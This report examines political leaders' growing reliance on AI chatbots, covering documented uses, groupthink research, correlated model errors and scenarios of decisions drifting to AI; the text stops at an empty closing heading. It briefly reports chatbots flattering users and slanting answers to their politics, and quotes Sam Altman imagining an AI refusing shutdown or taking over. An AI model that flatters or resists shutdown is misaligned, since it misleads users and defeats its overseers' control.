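# Political leaders' dependence on AI advice and the risks to their independent judgement

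## What leaders ask of AI, and what independent judgement means

Politicians, candidates and company heads now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for facts, speech drafts and legal arguments, and some ask for a view on a decision they face. Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, described his own use in an interview that the newspaper Dagens Industri published on 3 August 2025. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as saying that he used such tools "quite often", "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". His questions included what others had done and whether his government should think "the complete opposite".

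The reaction was mostly hostile. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things breeds overconfidence in it, and added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Signe Krantz wrote in the newspaper Aftonbladet that chatbots tend to produce what the user seems to want, which may differ from what the user needs to hear. Both remarks appear in Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT*. Some weeks later, *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) objected that European leaders who consult American chatbots risk handing their decision-making to companies under foreign control. Tavares runs a firm that analyses policy with AI, so he has an interest in the purpose-built tools he recommends instead. Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, defended him in The Guardian, saying that no security-sensitive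 information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them to get a rough idea.

Much of the later argument about leaders and AI develops one of these positions. If the spokesman is right, AI is one more adviser, and a leader can weigh its advice like any other. Dignum worries that decisions pass to AI systems a little at a time. Tavares fears that influence passes to whoever controls the system, and Krantz fears that the system flatters the person who asks. All four could be partly true, and different positions could apply to different leaders. Kristersson is still in office after parliament approved him for another term on 30 November 2026, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026).

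### Six uses, in order of how much of the decision they touch

"Second opinion" is a vague phrase that can cover asking an AI adviser for the population of a district or asking it which bill to sign. An AI adviser here means a chatbot or other AI system that a person consults for words, options, forecasts or recommendations. The uses below are ordered by how much of the decision they affect, from least to most.

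1. Looking up facts. Tommy Tuberville, a US senator from Alabama, passes long drives across his state by talking to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, as The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes. He compared it to talking to an expert. You don't know whether the answers are fully correct, he said, "but they put you on the right path". He was running for governor at the time and won in November, as Associated Press' *Republican Thomas Tuberville wins election for governor in Alabama* (2026) records.

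2. Drafting words. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's summary of an amendment into the public record of the annual defence bill, complete with a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna was unembarrassed: "Most staff use it."

3. Testing a message, that is, trying out an argument or a phrase before using it in public. Kent Roe, a member of South Dakota's House of Representatives, mulls over his talking points with chatbots, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). He also has Grok apply what he calls a "constitutional stress test" to draft bills, which is closer to testing the policy than the message.

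4. Listing options. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, gives Claude his unsorted thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and then prompts again, usually for four or five rounds. He described the routine to the weekly Die Zeit, and AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* retells it.

5. Recommending one option. Kristersson's second opinion comes closest among the open admissions, though he never said that an answer had changed a policy. There is also a suspicion about the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. Observers worked backwards from the published rates to a formula, and found that several chatbots give the same formula when someone asks how to fix a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, calls the case "admittedly unprovable". The match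 is weak evidence, since a simple formula may occur to officials and appear in chatbot answers independently.

6. Acting on the leader's behalf. There seems to be no public example of a national leader who lets an AI system act in his or her name. The nearest case is humbler: a Republican aide in Congress told The Washington Post that Claude runs his office's communications budget, the public money that pays for mail and advertisements to constituents.

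Most reported use falls low on this list. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 42% named background research among their uses of AI, 40% writing and editing, and 34% brainstorming. The figures combine leaders with their staff, so they are better evidence of how offices use AI than of how leaders themselves do.

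A request lower in this order isn't necessarily safer. Someone who asks only for facts still receives a selection of them, and that selection can settle the matter before anyone lists an option. Leaders are also more comfortable saying that they made one of the lower requests. Han (2026) reports in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* that when South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted an answer from Gemini in a political dispute, his office said he had been checking legal facts.

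### How a chatbot produces an answer

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that a likely continuation of a question is a useful reply.

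Besides the question, the text that the model continues usually includes standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), and it may include stored details about the user and pages the chatbot has just found on the web. Changing any of these changes the probabilities. AlgorithmWatch tried this with emails of the kind an official might handle. In one, the office of a centre-left German politician asked what the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports", and in another, the office of a centre-right one asked the same. The first office was told that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, both with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of switching the politician, but the emails also contained opposite worries about regulation, so the name alone may have had little effect. It adds that similar changes elsewhere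 made no difference.

A user's history can affect a chatbot's answers even when the user states no opinion. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who had political leanings but never declared an ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives.

The same question can also get a different answer on a second try, and companies sometimes alter a model or its system prompt without saying so, as Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. Roe deals with the variation by running some prompts "ten times or a hundred times over". This is a sensible way to average out random variation, but it doesn't remove a slant that comes from his wording or from the company's instructions.

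### What it would mean to lose one's judgement

In this report, independent judgement means the ability to reach, defend and revise a conclusion for reasons one understands, and to reject advice. It does not require a leader to think alone. A finance minister who adopts an economist's forecast keeps her independent judgement if she can explain why she finds the forecast persuasive and what would make her drop it. Because independent judgement is an ability, it is hard to assess from a single decision. Even a leader who agrees with an adviser ten times in a row may do so because the adviser was right each time.

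Over-reliance means accepting advice more often than its accuracy warrants. If an AI adviser answers seven questions out of ten correctly and a leader accepts nine of the answers, at least two of the answers she accepts are wrong. Over-reliance depends on both how often the leader accepts advice and how often the advice is right, so it can disappear when the adviser improves, without any change in the leader.

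More accurate AI would not restore a leader's independent judgement. A president who signs whatever an extremely accurate system recommends, and could not say why, is hardly over-relying on it if over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. But the president still has no independent judgement on those questions. Better AI therefore addresses concerns about bad decisions, but not concerns about who is governing.

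Delegation is knowingly giving a decision to someone or something else. Leaders do it all day, and they can usually take the decision back. Albania's government delegated, or at least announced that it would, when it presented Diella, an "AI minister" meant to handle public procurement. Drift is the gradual passing of decisions to AI systems without anyone choosing to hand them over, though the amount handed over may be the same. Delegation can turn into drift. The aide whose office budget Claude runs made some choice at the start, but he told The Washington Post that he hardly touches the spreadsheet any more and does not know all the rules on AI.

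People often conflate the claims that leaders use AI, that AI influences them, and that they cannot do without it, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Use is the easiest to establish, and it implies neither influence nor dependence. A senator can look up a figure with AI and vote as she would have anyway. Influence means that the leader thinks or does something different because of the answer, and it can reach a leader who never opens a chatbot, through a memo that an aide wrote with one. In the Penta survey, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. These are self-reports, and respondents may overestimate or underestimate the influence. Showing dependence would require taking the tool away and seeing what the person can still do. In a poll of 68 campaign professionals, described in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually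 Using AI*, 74% said AI would be essential to compete within the next cycle or two. This doesn't show dependence, because respondents were predicting what their rivals will do, and nobody had tested what the respondents can do without AI.

### Ambitious people without a staff

Much of the concern is about candidates for office, company founders and rising executives, who want power or are still building it. Many of them face as wide a range of questions as an established leader but don't have the staff to help. A first-time candidate, for example, may have a few volunteers and a chatbot subscription, but no officials like those who brief a prime minister and may notice a chatbot's mistakes.

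State legislators are the best-documented people in that position. Roe appraises farmland full time, sits on two other boards and serves in a legislature where all the lawmakers share about 60 staff for research and drafting. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, constituent email, speeches and bill drafting. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, told The Economist that research that once took hours now takes minutes, and that he worries chatbots "take away independent thought".

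Yet lawmakers without staff were already open to outside influence, because they relied on lobbyists for help. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, uses an AI chatbot to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and says she has caught some of them lying. The chatbot seems to have made her more independent, at least from lobbyists.

For founders and executives, the argument is mostly an inference from cases like these. They have some further reasons to lean on a chatbot, because it is available at midnight and asking it a basic question does not hurt their standing with a board or a rival. They also face fewer rules. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced AI tools, and those rules do not apply to founders. Having a staff does not reliably protect against dependence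 on AI either, because many aides now draft with the same chatbots.

### What the public evidence consists of

Outsiders learn about leaders' use of AI from admissions, leaks, slips, freedom of information requests, and software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. These sources can conflict, as they did in Wildberger's case. He told Die Zeit that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for his prompts, it replied that he had so far used no chatbots in his role as minister. A Bundestag paper describes the daily hours as private use. That would formally reconcile the two statements, but it is hard to see how a digital minister could structure his thoughts in a purely private capacity. In June 2026 Die Zeit reported that AI appeared to have largely generated several of his speeches and articles, based on text analyses. His ministry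 then confirmed that he uses AI "as a support tool", according to dpa's *German digital minister faces scrutiny for use of AI in official texts*.

Each kind of evidence is skewed or limited in its own way. Leaders admit to uses they think sound modern or harmless, and some give no details. Donald Trump told reporters that he uses AI but declined to say how. News reports can also exaggerate an admission. Raw Story's *Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT how to vote during long Alabama drives* (2026) is based on the Washington Post interview, in which Tuberville did not say that he asks ChatGPT how to vote. Slips like the one in Luna's office expose only careless users. Records requests produce only what a government counts as official and agrees to release. After one request produced the ChatGPT prompts of a British minister, Peter Kyle, the government refused broader requests as "vexatious". Text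 detection, when it is right, can identify AI wording in a speech, but not whether the minister or an aide prompted the chatbot, or whose idea the speech contained.

Metaxa and Engler note that some chatbot conversations vanish when the user closes the page, that the company holds the rest, and that nobody can find out afterwards how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if no one asked it then. Even a full record of a leader's prompts and the chatbot's answers would not show what the leader would have decided without them, and that comparison is necessary to establish influence. Experimenters can make it by giving advice to some people at random and not to others, but their subjects are seldom heads of government.

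## The view that AI is one more adviser

Kristersson's spokesman defended the prime minister's use of chatbots as a source of rough ideas. There is precedent for this, because leaders borrowed ideas and words long before AI. Alexander Hamilton helped George Washington write his Farewell Address. Few people think Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural address any less his own because William Seward, a recent rival whom he barely knew, helped with the ending. Lincoln had meant to close by asking "shall it be peace or the sword?" When he showed Seward the speech, Seward proposed a gentler ending, which Lincoln reworked into the passage about "the better angels of our nature", as the speechwriter C. Edwin Vilade recounts in *The President's Speech, From First Draft to Delivery* (2012).

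Presidents later put such helpers on the payroll. Warren Harding hired the first full-time presidential speechwriter, Judson Welliver, in 1921, and pollsters and strategists now also help shape a leader's message. Voters still judge the leader by what he decides and says, whoever drafted it. On this view, the leader's job is to choose among what advisers offer and to change what is wrong. Franklin Roosevelt's draft speech after the attack on Pearl Harbor called the day "a date which will live in world history", and he replaced "world history" with "infamy". A president who can edit a chatbot's paragraph in this way seems to have kept his judgement.

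By several accounts, President Warren Harding declined to discuss European affairs with a foreign correspondent and sent him to his speechwriter, Judson Welliver, explaining that "he handles these matters for me". Phelps and Pace, in *Judson Churchill Welliver, Wordsmith*, warn that the story is not necessarily corroborated. If it is true, Harding depended on Welliver about as heavily as people fear a leader will depend on a chatbot. The comparison with human advisers is therefore only partly reassuring, because some leaders lost their independence to human advisers too.

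### An adviser with no career at stake

A more ambitious version of the view is that AI improves a leader's judgement by giving advice that the staff won't. It draws on the psychologist Irving Janis, who studied how capable groups make terrible decisions. In what he called "groupthink", members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically.

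The main case in Janis's *Groupthink* is the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by exiles, which President John F. Kennedy had approved. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, objected strongly in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. Kennedy let Central Intelligence Agency officials rebut each doubt as soon as someone voiced it, and he did not call on Schlesinger when he asked for votes around the table. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push the matter. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

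Janis thought fear of punishment was only a small part of this. In his view, members absorb the group's norms and suppress their doubts without quite meaning to. His eight symptoms include self-censorship, an illusion that everyone agrees, and "mindguards", people who shield the leader from unwelcome information, as Robert Kennedy did. He recommended that the leader hide his preference at the start, that outside groups work separately on the same question, and that someone play devil's advocate at every meeting that weighs alternatives. He took many of these remedies from President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when much the same people decided well.

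This history is suggestive rather than conclusive. Janis already knew how the decisions had turned out when he chose which fiascos and successes to study, which makes it easy to find bad habits in the fiascos. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, he called his remedies hypothetical.

The political scientist Alexander George wanted a more structured process, which he called multiple advocacy, in which rival advisers argue for different options in front of the leader. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he gave the executive three jobs: to make sure that someone argues for each option of interest, to make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and to look for faults in the process before they affect her choice. A "custodian" runs the debate for her. In the American system this is the National Security Advisor, who manages the process so that the president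 hears the options argued freely (Moens, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*). George insisted that the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, because the two roles conflict.

A chatbot seems to fit both schemes because it has no career or cabinet friendships to protect. A leader can ask it for the case against her own plan before any subordinate knows what she prefers, which makes Janis's advice about hiding preferences easier to follow. Kristersson's question about thinking "the complete opposite" is a rough version of this request. A junior official without analysts can also use AI to build a case that competes with a large department's, which would help with George's problem of unequal resources.

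Dissent produced on request may work less well than real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people who really disagreed with the majority against three kinds of devil's advocate. The real dissenters led groups to more and better solutions than any of the role-players. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your thinking, while "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". The experiment used people, but a chatbot that will argue either side on request seems more like the role-players than the real dissenters.

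Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They split 96 people into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose role steered them towards a different choice. The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus. In some discussions, an AI system posted a question challenging the majority after every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with the process in these discussions, averaging 4.92 out of 7, against 3.79 without AI. An earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes a junior who felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion."

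But across the experiment, the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. In another version of the system, juniors sent objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors felt less safe with this version than without AI, because they watched the seniors dismiss their opinions. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The numbers are rough, because only about a dozen juniors tried each version. Still, the senior's remark points to a real weakness, which is that an adviser who risks nothing by objecting gives the listener less reason to take the objection seriously.

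Kennedy had Schlesinger's objections in writing and still went ahead, so a written warning from a chatbot might have done no better. Criticism is more promising when a leader asks for it because she wants it than when an experimenter imposes it on a group. Even then, George's point about the custodian applies. If one chatbot summarises all the advisers' memos and then recommends an option, it combines the two roles he wanted to keep apart.

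### Help that only the powerful could buy

Treating AI as another adviser could also make politics more equal, because a chatbot offers candidates without a staff some of the help that presidents get from speechwriters, lawyers and pollsters. Eric Wilson, who directs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, predicts in Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* that AI will make political consulting accessible to state and local campaigns. A supporter in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) goes further and promises commercials "just as good as the candidate that has $50 million in the bank". But a candidate can outsource the production of a commercial without getting any help with decisions, and advice on which promise to make matters more to her judgement.

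Campaigns short of money adopted AI tools rapidly, and many of the candidates said nothing in public about it, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026). A Washington Post count of campaign finance disclosures for the 2026 elections, cited in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found 39 congressional candidates paying for an OpenAI subscription. The true number of users is probably much higher, since free and personal accounts don't appear in those filings.

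Giving every campaign access to AI doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between rich and poor campaigns, because the rich ones can use it too. At a discussion described in *AI on the Ballot*, from Harvard's Ash Center, the maker of a fundraising tool called DonorAtlas acknowledged that it most benefits people who are already good at raising money: "We make the best better." The maker of Legislaide, a tool for legislative work, said that his product lowers barriers. Uptake also differs by party. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democratic operatives have been much slower than Republican ones to adopt AI, and that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini.

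A candidate who would otherwise have no adviser is likely to be better off with AI advice. But she then has only one adviser, and multiple advocacy requires several.

### What a human adviser can do that a chatbot can't

Bill Moyers, an aide to President Lyndon Johnson, doubted the bombing of North Vietnam. Johnson used to greet him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Janis treats this as a way of taming a dissenter by giving him a harmless role in the group. Yet Moyers eventually resigned and later publicly described the group's unspoken confidence that the other side would give in.

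When a human adviser resigns, the leader and the public learn that something may be wrong. A chatbot can refuse a request, but nobody outside the conversation hears of it, and the leader can rephrase the question or try a competitor. Investigators can question a human adviser about what she told the leader and why. They can also ask a chatbot for its reasons, but it will generate a new answer that may not describe how it produced its advice. However, a log of the original conversation, if anyone keeps it, is a more exact record than most people's memory of a meeting.

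Human advisers can also lose their jobs or reputations when they give bad advice. A company may have to answer for its chatbot as a product, but nobody at the company chose the particular advice that a minister received.

A good chief of staff also knows the leader's circumstances, including details the leader leaves out, such as a quarrel with the finance minister or a promise to a donor. A chatbot may have no record of either, and a leader who describes the problem badly will get advice on the wrong problem. The three officials whose objections Rusk withheld had learned of the Cuban plan without Kennedy asking for their opinion, whereas a chatbot without access to an office's files would have had no information about it.

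Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that this objection sets an ideal adviser against an ordinary chatbot. Real advisers flatter, protect their careers and keep quiet, as Rusk and Schlesinger did, and the public seldom learns what they said. The reply is good where AI supplements a staff but less convincing where AI replaces one, because the leader then loses the people who might have resigned or bypassed her.

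Joanna Bryson, who researches AI governance, argues in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that the safeguard is the people around the leader. A South Korean journalist asked her how anyone can tell whether a president remains in control or merely endorses a machine's conclusion. She answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that the more important the decisions, the more important it is that leaders are "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She also wants leaders to say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She warned that a chatbot may not have based its answer on the sources it lists, but people can still read those sources and see whether they agree with the answer.

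Bryson's answer conditionally supports the "one more adviser" view, treating a leader's use of AI as tolerable if courts, reporters, colleagues and opponents can still challenge the result. It also raises the difficulty that those people may be asking the same chatbots. For hard questions, Bryson herself tries several independent models, "preferably from different countries and knowledgebases", as she would ask people from different academic backgrounds. How much that helps depends on how independent the models are.

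### When rivals consult the same few models

Suppose that five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The leader follows the majority. The majority is right when three, four or all five are right, and the probabilities add up like this:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority of the five advisers is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for any single adviser. If all five instead quietly ask the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, and repeat its answer, they always agree and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

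| Five advisers | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 83.7% | 0.2% |
| All repeat one model that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| All repeat one model that is right 85% of the time | 85% | 15% |

The last row is a point in AI's favour. A model that is right more than 83.7% of the time beats a majority vote of five independent people who are each right 70% of the time, and models keep improving. But if all five rely on the model, none of them objects when it is wrong. This matters a great deal if the five are a government, its opposition and three newspapers, because a democracy relies on some of them noticing the others' mistakes. The leader may also take their agreement as confirmation, which is how Janis thought unanimous groups become so sure of themselves.

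Kleinberg and Raghavan formally modelled this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared tool can look best to each person who uses it and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because its failures affect them all at once.

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, to more than 70 models. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 for identical texts. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the most common was that time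 is a river. Rival politicians who ask different chatbots for a slogan might therefore get much the same one.

Those scores are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. The lower end of the original range is close to that score. Some convergence remains, since pairs of answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In a new test with 15 recent models, the river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. But people might also say "river", and the original study had no human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

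Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do, as Kim, Garg and colleagues report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). That makes the worry about slogans and speeches reasonable, even if the early numbers overstated it.

On factual questions, the concern is that models share mistakes, since two models that are both right will agree anyway. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, the pair picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore give leaders fewer wrong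 answers, but a larger share of those wrong answers may be common to several models. Models agree on errors partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the researcher's choice of baseline.

Forecasts are closer to what leaders want from advisers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model traded predictions and had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the nine extra copies did not measurably improve accuracy.

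Consulting models from different companies may not add much more independent advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent advisers is N / (1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of advisers and r is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, five human advisers would be worth 2.3 to 3.6 independent ones, and five models about 1.2.

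The gap is probably smaller than that. The human figures come from other studies that asked different questions, and any forecasters' errors will show some correlation because an unlikely event surprises everyone who thought it unlikely. The models were also older, from the period of GPT-4o. But human advisers read the same polls and newspapers, so they were never fully independent either. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on a forecasting website, though the test had little power to detect this and used human forecasts from soon after ChatGPT's release.

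Users can partly counter this sameness by asking differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including an instruction to work out what answer most models would give and then give a different one. The best rewording cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Rewording may help a speechwriter who wants a less worn metaphor, but it is little use for a forecast, because an instruction to be different doesn't indicate which way the model is wrong.

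Private information is a more promising remedy. Two rivals who give the same model their own polling, their knowledge of a district and what a union leader told them in confidence will probably get different advice, and some of the difference will reflect real facts. If five advisers judged for themselves on half of the questions and repeated the shared model on the rest, the majority would be right 76.8% of the time, about halfway between the results for advisers who always judge for themselves and advisers who always repeat the model. But the differences have to come from facts. If they come from a chatbot's tendency to agree with whoever is asking, neither rival's mistakes will be corrected.

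Using models from different countries, as Bryson prefers, probably gives less variety than she would hope. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a similarity score of 0.81, near the top of the range. Both began a description of an iPhone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

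## The view that decisions pass to AI systems, by drift or by choice

At a conference on bank capital on 22 July 2025, an audience member asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, what keeps him up at night. He named three dangers: an enemy might get superintelligent AI first and use it as a weapon, an AI system might refuse to let its makers turn it off, or AI models might "kind of accidentally take over the world". He found the last one harder to imagine. He asked what would happen if a US president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" but can't really understand it either. He imagined doing the same at OpenAI and telling this future model, "I fully hand it over." He said this "might be the right decision in any individual case", but society would then have passed much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't fully understand (Federal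 Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025).

Altman took the idea from chess. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a person and a computer together could still outplay either alone. The computer offered several moves and the person picked one. Then computers improved until the person's choices only made the play worse. Altman put this period at two or three months, but teams of people and computers were still winning open tournaments in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory. He is right about how the period ended. But chess games have a winner, so anyone can count how often the human's changes lost, while few of a president's decisions allow such a count.

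### How drift would work

Suppose a prime minister lets an AI system draft her answers to parliament. She edits the drafts, but the system has already selected the facts and arguments in them. Soon she has it summarise the departments' proposals, and she reads about only the three options, out of nine, that the summary includes. Since the system has already compared the options, she can ask which is best by adding one line to her request.

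A leader can reject an AI system's recommendations with little political risk until they have a good record. After that, a failed policy does her more damage if she chose it against the system's advice. Her opponents will ask why she ignored the system, and she will find it hard to defend a decision based on a hunch. Had she followed the recommendation, she could say that she took the best advice available.

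Her finance ministry then notices that it pays dozens of analysts to check recommendations that are seldom wrong, and cuts their jobs. Young people may anticipate the cuts and stop training as analysts before they happen. Finally, rivals who follow the system closely make faster and better decisions, and a leader who insists on working things out for herself falls behind. Altman cited a remark that had stuck with him, that a business may not continue to exist if it doesn't adopt AI. In another talk (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*), he asked when the president of a major country will be unable to do the job without heavy use of AI.

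In this scenario, nobody decides to hand over the government, and the AI system has no goals of its own. That makes the argument more plausible than stories about machines that seize power, but it still requires all five moves after drafting to happen. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The moves aren't independent, because a very accurate system makes all of them more likely, and pressure from rivals could come early and speed up the others.

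The public evidence mostly covers the early stages. Leaders admit to using AI to draft text and list options, and the congressional aide who hardly touches the budget that Claude runs is a small example of a later stage. The political penalty for refusing AI advice is so far hypothetical. Kristersson's critics attacked him for consulting a chatbot, and no leader seems to have faced an inquiry for ignoring one. As long as voters dislike government by chatbot, a leader has a reason to reject a chatbot's advice now and then, or at least to hide that she follows it.

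### Why governments need people

One leader's drift would matter less if voters could correct the government's course. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this protection is weaker than it looks. In their account, governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments can't function without them. A state needs workers to pay taxes, police and soldiers to carry out orders, and officials to apply the law. All of them can refuse or use their discretion, even under a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states tolerable. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

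AI could gradually remove the state's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less need for educated, productive citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would let it keep order without relying on people who might disobey. If AI systems also write and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to deal with the legal system without AI of their own. At a stage that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, life may be comfortable and elections may continue. Politicians still formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is".

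Governments would have ordinary reasons to let decisions pass to AI systems. Other states would be adopting AI, which is faster and cheaper than officials and does not build a rival power base or object on grounds of conscience. Repairing one part of the system can also weaken another. For example, taxing AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs protects their incomes, but it makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

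The main precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and tends to answer less to its citizens. Norway fits the theory poorly, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Perhaps institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. If so, older democracies are safer than the theory implies, at least for a while.

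*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a real gap, because people who are losing their incomes and influence might not let companies keep building AI. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that 57% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the same companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Neither side has much evidence about whether public opposition or the companies' influence is stronger.

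### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a government might lack the right to rule its citizens by methods they can't follow, even if it treated them well. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people inside the system can do, even if people are still formally in charge.

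He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so very different products end up side by side. This wastes less space than sorting by type. The workers understand that purpose, but none of them can find anything without the software.

Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens the legitimacy of government, because legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it, and such reliance reduces their scope for both. To understand a decision in his sense, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors that lead to it. They don't have to read the code, but it isn't enough to tell them that the system usually gets good results. He thinks the threat "can sneak up on us", because governments start with systems that are fairly easy to follow and adopt each later one for a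 good reason.

He doesn't conclude that governments should refuse to use algorithms. He cites evidence that they predict some things better than human experts, and a short-staffed tax office would miss a lot of fraud without them. Well-built systems might also avoid some of the biases of human officials. He considers several ways to keep people involved, starting with human review, but doubts that any would be enough by itself. A reviewer who can't interpret a system's reasons, for example, would struggle to challenge its decisions.

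*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights, or of duties that those in power owe the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. This reply is more convincing for a fully automated authority than for a prime minister who uses AI, because she owes parliament her reasons. If an AI system recommends closing a hospital and she can't explain why, she fails in that duty, even if the recommendation was good.

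### When the system has the better record

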